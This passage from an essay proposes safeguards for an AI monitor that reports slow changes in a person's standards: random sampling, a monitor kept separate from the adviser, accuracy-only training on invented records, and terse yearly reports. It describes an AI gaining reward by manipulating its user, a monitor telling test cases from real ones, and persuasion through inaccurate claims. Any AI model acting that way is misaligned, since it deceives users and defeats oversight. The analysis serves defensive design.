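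Drawing the cases at random prevents the monitor from choosing convenient ones. Misleading summaries are harder to stop, but the woman can insist on seeing the full records behind each report. She won't have time to read twenty years of them, so she should check a random sample. If the monitor has misreported 5% of the entries, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. This check works for factual errors, such as a changed number. She may still accept a slanted interpretation if she has come to share its slant, so a friend should read part of the sample too.

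Separating the monitor from any AI adviser reduces the incentive to change her. If one system both advises her and scores better when the reported gap is small, it can improve its score by changing her. The company should score a separate monitor only on accuracy. For example, it could test the monitor on invented records in which a person's standard has moved by a known amount, and reward it for reporting that amount. Her later approval would play no part in the monitor's training, and reassurance would no longer earn +9. The monitor might still behave differently with real customers if it learned to recognise the invented records. And if both systems are built on the same language model, the monitor may miss the adviser's mistakes because it makes the same ones.

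A separate monitor can also produce much less text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. When limited to human message length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so short messages aren't harmless. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. A yearly table of numbers, with a link to the records and no advice, would give a monitor far fewer opportunities to persuade than a weekly conversation.

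Reporting once a year would delay a warning by up to a year, which matters little when the change takes decades. Based on the rough calculation above, annual reporting could greatly reduce the monitor's influence.
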